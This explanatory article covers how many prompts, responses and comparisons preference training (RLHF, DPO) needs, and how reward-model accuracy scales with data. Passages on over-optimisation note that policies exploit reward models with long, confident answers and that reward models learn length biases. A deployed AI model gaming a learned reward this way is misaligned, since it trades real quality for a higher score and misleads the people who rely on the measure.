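# Data efficiency of preference learning: how many prompts and how large a validation set are needed

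## Preference training and the data it uses

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. A judge marks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like it more likely. Developers use it for qualities they can't write as a formula, such as a helpful tone, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

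Preference training comes late in the making of a model, usually after instruction tuning. A base model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then shows it example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents preference training alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. Training recipes for leading models in 2026 vary widely, and preference training is one stage among several.

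### One prompt through the process

A prompt is the input that the model responds to, such as "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue." The model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the response ends, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. The model can therefore be seen as a policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

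Suppose a model responds to the same prompt twice, once with a few sentences about sunlight bouncing around in the air and once with a paragraph on Rayleigh scattering and the fourth power of the wavelength. A labeller reads both and marks the first as better. That judgement is one comparison, and the prompt with its chosen and rejected responses is a preference pair. Many labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly uses only which response was chosen.

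The "chosen" response in a pair is only the one judged better than the other. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong, or both right, and the model can still learn from the pair. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators, other language models and votes on public posts such as Reddit comments as sources of rankings. Some methods let a model label its own responses without any ground truth to check them against.

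### From two scores to a probability

To learn from such pairs, training needs a rule that connects the quality of a response with the chance that a judge picks it. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

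Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the child-friendly answer has a score of 1.5 and the technical one 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Under the model, the child-friendly answer wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would again give 0.73, because only the gap enters the formula. A single score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another.

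The formula assumes that the other 27 judgements are noise around one shared scale of quality, although they may come from people who consistently want the technical answer. It also requires preferences to be transitive. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as the reason for a family of methods that treat preference learning as a game and don't use a single score. Most preference training uses Bradley-Terry despite this restriction.

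### Two routes from pairs to a trained policy

The older route begins by training a reward model: a language model with a changed last layer, so that it outputs one score for a prompt and response. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ is its adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the judge's choice. For the scores above, it is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. A reward model that scores the two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on the pair, and one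 that scores the rejected response higher by the same gap has a loss of 1.31.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against this reward model. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

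$\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is a set of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training started. The last term penalises distance from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and their recipe became standard.

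Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and used the fact that its best solution has a known form. For any reward $r$, the optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

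$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What is left is $\beta$ times the shift in a response's log-probability away from the reference policy. For the policy in training, call that shift $h_\theta(x,y)$, so that the response's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{h_\theta(x,y)}$:

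$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = e^{h_\theta(x,y)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Putting $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the score in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The other symbols are the same as before, and the average again runs over the preference pairs. $h_\theta$ is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy did, and negative when it makes the response less likely. The two policies are identical when training starts, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for every response and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and after some training the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 while that of the rejected response has fallen by 3. The gap is then $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the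 loss has dropped to 0.47. The next update also gives this pair less weight, because each pair is weighted by how wrongly the policy still orders it.

The loss would be the same if the chosen response had become less likely by 3 and the rejected one by 8. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall, as common in DPO. It is one reason to be careful about judging progress by the loss, which can keep improving when the win rate does not.

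The routes also differ in how much memory they use and what data they need. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classic route has to hold four models in memory at once, while DPO holds two. Basic DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset. Reinforcement learning samples new responses from the policy as it changes, so it needs more prompts, but these need no labels because the reward model scores the responses. When a developer reports training on 30,000 prompts, the number could refer to prompts with comparisons or prompts without them, and the labelling costs of the two are very different.

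### Where the prompts go

InstructGPT makes a convenient example, because Ouyang and colleagues kept the sets apart and published their sizes.

| Use of the prompts | What comes with each prompt | In InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comparisons | Two or more responses and a judge's preference | About 33,000 training prompts |
| Training the policy | Reinforcement learning: no label. DPO: the preference pair itself | About 31,000 prompts, no human labels |
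| Validation | Responses from candidate models, with a score or judgement | Choosing among versions of a model |
| Test | Responses from the finished model, with a judgement | Prompts from customers absent from the training data |

A further 13,000 or so prompts came with answers written by labellers, for the instruction tuning that went before.

A validation set consists of prompts or pairs held out from training. Developers use it to choose settings, compare checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and decide when to stop. A test set is also held out, but developers use it only once, after making all their choices, to report the result. They keep the two separate because a model's score is less reliable on data used to select it. If a developer scores ten checkpoints on the same validation set and keeps the best, some of that checkpoint's lead is luck, and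 its validation score will tend to overstate how good it is.

Ouyang and colleagues made such a choice when setting up a fair baseline. Two of them each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get the untuned GPT-3 model to follow instructions, and they chose the text with the highest reward-model score on the validation prompts.

One customer's prompts tend to resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and evaluation sets. Ouyang and colleagues split by user, so nobody whose prompts were in the training set appeared in the validation or test set. Outsiders can rarely check whether the developers of commercial models kept training and evaluation data separate. Lambert notes that nobody outside a laboratory can know which public benchmarks it tuned on and which it held back.

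### KL divergence, over-optimisation and win rate

The penalty in the reinforcement learning objective is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started from. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If only two responses were possible, and training moved their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence would be $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It is 0 when the probabilities haven't changed. Real policies have too many possible responses to compute the full sum, so implementations sample responses from the trained policy and average the log-ratio. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate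 and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert says many recent reasoning models are trained without it because rewards that a program can verify are harder to exploit.

Over-optimisation means that a policy exploits its reward. A reward model only approximates the judgement it learned from, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds responses that score well without being better, such as long and confident ones. The proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers who study this in simulation use another model in place of the human judge. That model's score is the gold reward, and the reward model trained on its labels supplies the proxy. DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too.

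Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. Testing on held-out prompts will reveal overfitting, but it will reveal over-optimisation only if a different judge does the scoring, because the reward model used in training will make the same kinds of mistakes on the new prompts.

The usual result from such a judge is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response to another's. If a judge compares two models on 200 test prompts and prefers the new model's response on 120, the new model's win rate is 60 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent means no difference on average. The win rate can change if the other model, the judge or the set of prompts changes.

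### Three questions inside "how much data?"

The question of how much data preference training needs has no single answer, because it runs together three things that depend on different counts.

Judges are noisy, so learning what they prefer depends on the number of comparisons. With the 73 per cent preference from the example, a single comparison is wrong about one time in four. The majority of eleven independent comparisons of the same pair is still wrong about one time in twenty.

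Applying the preference to new prompts is a separate problem, and extra comparisons on the old prompt may not help with it at all. The labeller's choice about the blue sky fits the rules "use simple words for children", "keep it short" and "leave out the physics" equally well. A hundred more judgements on those two responses would not distinguish between these rules, but one comparison on a prompt from a physics student might. Generalising to new prompts depends on how many prompts the training data contains and how much they differ.

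Developers need held-out prompts to check whether preference training improved a model, and they need more of them to detect smaller gains. A model that wins on 12 of 20 prompts has a win rate of 60 per cent, but two equally good models could easily produce that result by chance. The number of held-out prompts needed does not depend on the size of the training set, so a developer who trains on a handful of prompts may need hundreds more for validation.

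## Counting the data: prompts, responses and comparisons

A developer who reports 10,000 comparisons may have collected one pair on each of 10,000 prompts, or 100 pairs on each of 100 prompts. The two sets would cost about the same to label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, or $1,000 to $7,000 for 10,000 pairs. But the 100-prompt set usually contains much less information, because pairs from the same prompt tend to repeat each other.

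Ranking $K$ responses to one prompt gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 15 responses are enough for 105 pairs. The InstructGPT labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Many of these pairs follow from others. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so the eight pairs of adjacent responses in a ranking of nine determine all 36.

### Effective sample size

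Suppose a developer wants to know how often judges prefer the shorter of two responses. The shorter one wins nearly every time when the prompt asks for an explanation for a six-year-old, and loses nearly every time when it asks for a detailed travel plan. After seeing which response judges prefer in one pair, the developer can therefore partly predict their preferences in the next nine pairs from the same prompt.

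The within-prompt correlation $r$ measures how predictable they are (here $r$ is a correlation and not a reward). It is 0 if pairs from the same prompt are no more alike than pairs from different prompts, and 1 if every pair from a prompt gives the same answer. Let each comparison have variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of $m$ comparisons on one prompt contains $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of that prompt's average, and averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides it again by $n$:

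$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)r\big].$$

An average of $N$ independent comparisons has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give an equally precise average:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With 1,000 prompts, 10 pairs each and $r = 0.3$, this is $10{,}000/3.7$, or about 2,700. The table shows three ways to lay out the same 10,000 comparisons.

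| Layout | Effective size if r = 0.1 | Effective size if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 pair each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 pairs each | about 5,300 | about 2,700 |
| 100 prompts, 100 pairs each | about 920 | about 330 |

As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches a ceiling of $n/r$. At $r = 0.3$, adding pairs can't make 1,000 prompts equivalent to more than about 3,300 independent comparisons. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, and the actual value depends on the prompts and on what the developer wants to average.

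Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound with the same structure. It limits how far a policy's average reward on $n$ prompts, with $K$ responses to each, can be from its average over all prompts. One term of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and another as $1/\sqrt{nK}$, so extra responses per prompt reduce only the second. For a fixed total number of responses, the bound is tightest with one response per prompt.

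That changes when new prompts are expensive. Tang and colleagues split the variance into a part between prompts and a part between responses to the same prompt, and $r$ is the first part's share of the total. If each prompt has a fixed cost $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and each response a cost $c_{\text{response}}$, the best number of responses per prompt is roughly

$$K^{*} \approx \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{response}}}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

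With $r = 0.3$ and a prompt that takes ten times as much compute as a response, $K^{*}$ is about 5. The calculation was meant for compute, but the reasoning should also apply to a labeller's time when they have to read a long document before judging any summary of it.

### What the formula leaves out

The effective sample size describes the precision of one average, but preference training has to learn many things at once, and $r$ differs for each. A preference for short answers may hardly vary within a prompt, so one pair gives most of the information that prompt can provide about it. The difference between a correct proof and a subtly wrong one may only become clear from several attempts at the same problem.

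Redundant comparisons can also harm training, but the formula treats them as harmless and nearly worthless. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all their pairs into one dataset and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model sees it eight times per pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their loss. Lambert notes that averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. The problem persists with newer models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of five hypotheses each. Five hypotheses make ten pairs, and the researchers left some out to prevent overfitting.

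Finally, the formula assumes that the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. The bound from Tang and colleagues has a separate term for the reward model's error, which grows as the prompts and responses it scores differ more from its training data. Increasing $n$ or $K$ does not reduce that term.

### More questions or more solutions

Experiments are needed to measure the trade-off between more questions and more solutions per question. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran one for reward models in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, they kept all the questions and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the other, they sampled 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. The two series overlap in size because 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both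 give 55,000 solutions.

Each reward model was tested on solutions that a 9-billion-parameter chat model wrote to 500 problems, with either 4 or 64 solutions per problem. Accuracy was the share of problems for which the solution with the highest reward was correct. For training sets of equal size, accuracy was consistently higher with more questions than with more solutions per question, and the gap was wider with 64 candidates than with 4. With 40 training solutions per question, accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions, while adding solutions per question also helped, but less.

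This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it comes from mathematics, where each solution has a right-or-wrong label. The reward model learned to classify single solutions, so it did not need pairs. The dataset with the fewest solutions per question still had five, so the experiment did not test whether two would be better than five.

### Responses sampled during policy training

In reinforcement learning, an extra response takes computing time but no labelling. Hou and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. They enlarged the batches in proportion, so every run had the same number of updates, but the run with 16 responses per prompt used 16 times as many in total as the run with one. The experiment therefore tested whether more sampling helps at all, not how to allocate a fixed budget.

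Most of the gain came between one response and four. Before this training, the model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model it reached 52.3 on four responses per prompt and 53.0 on sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model the scores were 53.5 and 53.6. On AlignBench, which they used to test general chat, performance fell markedly at sixteen. (Adding prompts to policy training also brought little after the early stages, which a later section takes up.)

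The figure of four has not held up as a general rule. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems with checkable answers, sampling between 8 and 2,048 responses per problem. The best number rose with the computing budget until it levelled off, at 512 for a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems and earlier for harder ones. When they cut the set to 500 problems, the best number levelled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. The number of prompts therefore limited how many responses were worth sampling, much as $n/r$ limits the effective sample size.

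The training method is part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against the average of the other responses to the same prompt. If the responses in a group are all wrong or all right, they give no signal about which to prefer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of 4 contains a correct solution only 34 per cent of the time, while a group of 16 does so 81 per cent of the time. Sampling one response per prompt is best for estimating an average, but it would give such a method no training signal. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on one problem can undo progress on another, and that larger groups make progress more even.

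The right number of responses also differs from prompt to prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) reports that the number of attempts before the first correct solution varies substantially across questions, and proposes a way to divide a fixed total of responses unevenly among them. A checkable answer is also harder to exploit than a learned reward, which may be another reason heavy sampling helped Cheng and colleagues but not Hou and colleagues.

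### Open-ended preferences

On data about helpfulness and tone, which have no answer key, the first direct comparison instead favored more responses per prompt over more prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 24,000 prompts with two responses each against 12,000 prompts with four, so the number of judged responses was the same. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on whole rankings had a reward score of 57.5 with the 12,000 prompts and 55.2 with the 24,000.

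The two datasets have the same number of responses but different numbers of pairs. Four ranked responses contain six pairs, so the 12,000 prompts supplied 72,000 pairs, while the 24,000 prompts with two responses each supplied only 24,000. The training method also had the model imitate the top-ranked response, and the best of four tends to be better than the best of two. When Song and colleagues trained the same model by imitation alone, switching to four responses still gained 1.5 points. A good part of the advantage therefore seems to come from imitating better examples.

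Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, took this trade-off much further. They also fixed the number of judged responses, but used only the best and worst response to each prompt as a pair for DPO. They used a reward model in place of a human labeller. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the model before training, according to a different reward model.

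| Responses per prompt | Share of prompts used | General instructions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 1/4 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% | not run | not run |

The small differences in the table are not reliable, and a second judge model ranked the helpfulness results differently. The large drops, at 128 responses for general instructions and at 8 for harmlessness, appear with both judges. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a few very good responses, while learning harmlessness requires a wider range of situations. That is a guess, but it fits the idea that $r$ depends on what the model has to learn.

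Making more pairs out of the same responses seems to help very little. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, tested this on 64,000 prompts with four responses each, increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then to 383,000, which is nearly every possible pair. Average performance after DPO was about the same, and three benchmarks got slightly worse. By the formula, six pairs per prompt should be worth 2.4 times as much as one pair at $r = 0.3$. That estimate was too high here, presumably because the six pairs reuse the same four responses. Adding new prompts did improve performance in the same set of experiments.

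Tests from 2025 mostly keep the prompts fixed and add responses, so they show how quickly extra responses stop helping but not how they compare with extra prompts. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that DPO stops improving with more samples per prompt when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In *DCRM* (2025), training with five responses per prompt raised one benchmark score from 12.6 to 22.4, and using eight raised it to 23.4. All the responses came from a single model, which limits how different they can be.

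*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the preferred response from a larger pool when human labels are scarce, so that each comparison is a better one. When a model can label cheaply, the paper recommends small pools and more comparisons. The advice for scarce human labels assumes that picking the best of $N$ responses is easy. The paper estimates that this takes about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs $N-1$ comparisons in total. Picking the best of eight long responses therefore takes seven comparisons, and those labels might be more useful on new prompts.

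The open-ended results and the mathematics result are both consistent with collecting about four or five responses per prompt and spending the rest of a labelling budget on new prompts. On open-ended tasks, Song and colleagues, and Jinnai and Honda, found that four responses per prompt can match or beat two, even with half as many prompts. In mathematics, Hou and colleagues started at five responses and found that adding new questions was a better use of data than going up to 40 responses.

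### When prompts repeat each other

Counting prompts can also overstate the amount of data. If 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings each, the formula applies to prompts grouped by request. With one pair per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between wordings of the same request, the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Pooled datasets often contain duplicates. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, drew 5,551 prompts from seven sources. A first filter for language and format reduced these to 4,275, of which 712 were exact duplicates and 192 were near-duplicates. Removing these left 3,371 distinct prompts, so counting all 4,275 would have overstated the number by about 27 per cent.

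Song and colleagues tried to account for repetition by multiplying the square root of the number of prompts by the share of two-word sequences in the data that were distinct. This measure tracked the trained model's reward much more closely than the raw number of prompts did, with about a quarter of the squared error. However, they chose the square root by hand for this dataset, which partly explains the good fit. When they used word overlap to pick 6,000 additional prompts, the results were better than with randomly chosen prompts in five of six comparisons, mostly by less than one point.

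Adding distinct prompts can also fail to improve training. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to one million old ones and saw no improvement in policy training. They attributed this to the policy exploiting the reward model on many of the new prompts. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) held the number of pairs at 30,000 and got different results depending on which prompts and pairs they used.

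Near-duplicates are the hardest to count, because similar wording does not guarantee a similar preference. "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" and "Explain to a physics student why the sky is blue" share most of their words, so a filter based on overlap might well delete one of them. But both are worth keeping, because judges would probably want opposite things from the two answers. "My daughter is six and wants to know about the colour of the sky" asks for nearly the same answer as the first prompt, but would pass the filter because the two share few words.

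## Reward model accuracy and the number of comparisons

Developers usually judge whether they have enough comparisons by the reward model's held-out accuracy, which is the share of pairs kept out of training on which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3.

### Why accuracy can't reach 100 per cent

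The held-out labels come from judges who disagree with each other. If 73 per cent of judges prefer the simple explanation of the blue sky, a reward model can match a randomly chosen judge on that pair at most 73 per cent of the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists subjective judgement, cognitive biases and disagreement between annotators as causes of labelling errors in real preference datasets.

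The rate at which judges agree gives a rough estimate of the ceiling on reward model accuracy. For one pair, let $d$ be the share of judges who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the other. Two judges chosen at random agree with probability $(1+d^2)/2$. The best possible reward model always picks the more popular response, so it matches a random judge with probability $(1+d)/2$. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, $d$ would be 0.68 and the ceiling would be 84 per cent. If judges were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 73 per cent. The true ceiling should lie between these two figures.

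Disagreement also makes progress look smaller than it is. If $d$ is 0.68 on every pair and a reward model's agreement with the majority rises from 80 to 90 per cent of pairs, its measured accuracy rises only from about 70 to 77 per cent.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of one group of judges, whether or not those choices are right, so a bad habit that all the judges share does not lower the maximum accuracy it can reach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, so a reward model becomes more accurate by giving such links a high score. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers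 only about 63 per cent of the time, less often than the reward models did.

### The first measurements

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained their reward models on about 16,000 and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the reward model's parameters raised it by only about 0.4. The trend for model size was noisy, but by these estimates doubling the data improved accuracy as much as making the model about twenty times larger. With 5,500 test pairs, measured accuracy typically varies by about 0.6 points by chance, so the effect of one doubling of the data is just large enough to detect.

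Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to reward models of up to 52 billion parameters:

$$A \approx 0.72 + a\,\log\frac{P}{P_0} + b\,\log\frac{D}{D_0}.$$

$A$ is the accuracy, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The reference sizes are $P_0 = 100$ billion parameters and $D_0 = 80{,}000$ comparisons, and the fitted slopes are $a = 0.007$ and $b = 0.015$. They wrote only "log", and the base matters. Doubling $D$ adds 1.5 points if the logarithm is in base 2, 1.0 if it is natural and 0.45 if it is in base 10. Elsewhere in their appendices they put log(64) at about 4.2, which is true only of the natural logarithm. The gain per doubling of the data is therefore

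$$0.015 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.0104,$$

or about one percentage point. Doubling the number of parameters adds about half a point.

The formula implies that the number of comparisons needed rises steeply with accuracy. A 52-billion-parameter reward model should reach about 71.5 per cent with 80,000 comparisons and about 75 per cent with 800,000. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 22 million, far more than the formula is based on, and noisy labels might cap accuracy below that level.

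The fit is also rough. Bai and colleagues trained each model once through the data and tracked its accuracy along the way, rather than training a separate model for each dataset size, so the figure for 40,000 comparisons comes from an unfinished run. Their conversations contained about four comparisons each, so $D$ overstates the number of independent comparisons. The formula covers only the helpfulness data. When they trained on a dataset of text summaries instead, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the results.

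### The gain depends on the dataset

By 2024, published figures for how accuracy grows with the number of comparisons differed widely. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite one study of summaries in which each doubling of the data added 1.1 points of accuracy up to about 65,000 comparisons, and another in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million. To see how much of the difference came from the data, they trained the same models on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

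The gain per doubling was highest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where it averaged 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller models. Because the gain depends on both the dataset and the model, a developer can't apply the figure from *WebGPT* to another project.

These gains were on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin also tested the 7-billion-parameter chat model on RewardBench, a public benchmark of pairs about chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets, more data did not improve scores on most tasks, and it sometimes lowered them. Choosing a relevant dataset mattered more on this benchmark than making it larger. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 of its examples did better than 140,000 of the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from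 Bai and colleagues.

They also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30 per cent of the training pairs. The reward models still reached between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. If 90 per cent of judges prefer a response, it is labelled as chosen 66 per cent of the time after the swaps, because $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. Accuracy mostly holds up because it depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, and the swaps move the scores closer together but mostly preserve their order.

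Swapping 30 per cent of labels still loses a lot of information. It shrinks the margin of every majority to 40 per cent of its former size, so measuring a close preference equally well would take about $1/0.4^2 \approx 6$ times as many comparisons. The small drop in accuracy despite this loss is consistent with the small gains from doubling the number of comparisons.

### Fifteen million forum votes

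Forum votes have supplied tens of millions of comparisons, more than hired annotators can easily provide. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tested them on twelve sets of pairs from other sources. They mainly measured the Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs, where lower is better.

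The results depended on what the test pairs measured:

- **Adversarial pairs**, where one response has a planted error or wanders off the topic. The loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
- **Objective pairs**, such as right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the test sets and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones.
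- **Subjective pairs**, where people or GPT-4 had picked the response they preferred. The loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases rose, whatever the size of the model.

Part of the explanation is that longer answers tend to get more votes, and the models learned this very early in training. At that stage, they were right on 82 per cent of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57 per cent of those in which the shorter one had. Nearly all the later improvement was on pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so most of the 15 million pairs went towards correcting a preference for length that the models had learned from the first few. A model that has unlearned this preference does worse on a test whose judges favour long answers.

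When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the smaller one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. On HelpSteer2, a set labelled by trained annotators, the correction made almost no difference. Style therefore can't be the whole reason, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the preferences of forum voters and the judges in these tests also differ in other ways.

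The useful amount of data also varied from test to test. The 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses from a chat model, and AI judges scored its picks on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the picks were best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, they kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after training on three labelled datasets, with and without earlier training on the forum pairs.

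| Labelled dataset | Human preferences: without forum pairs | With | Mathematics: without forum pairs | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

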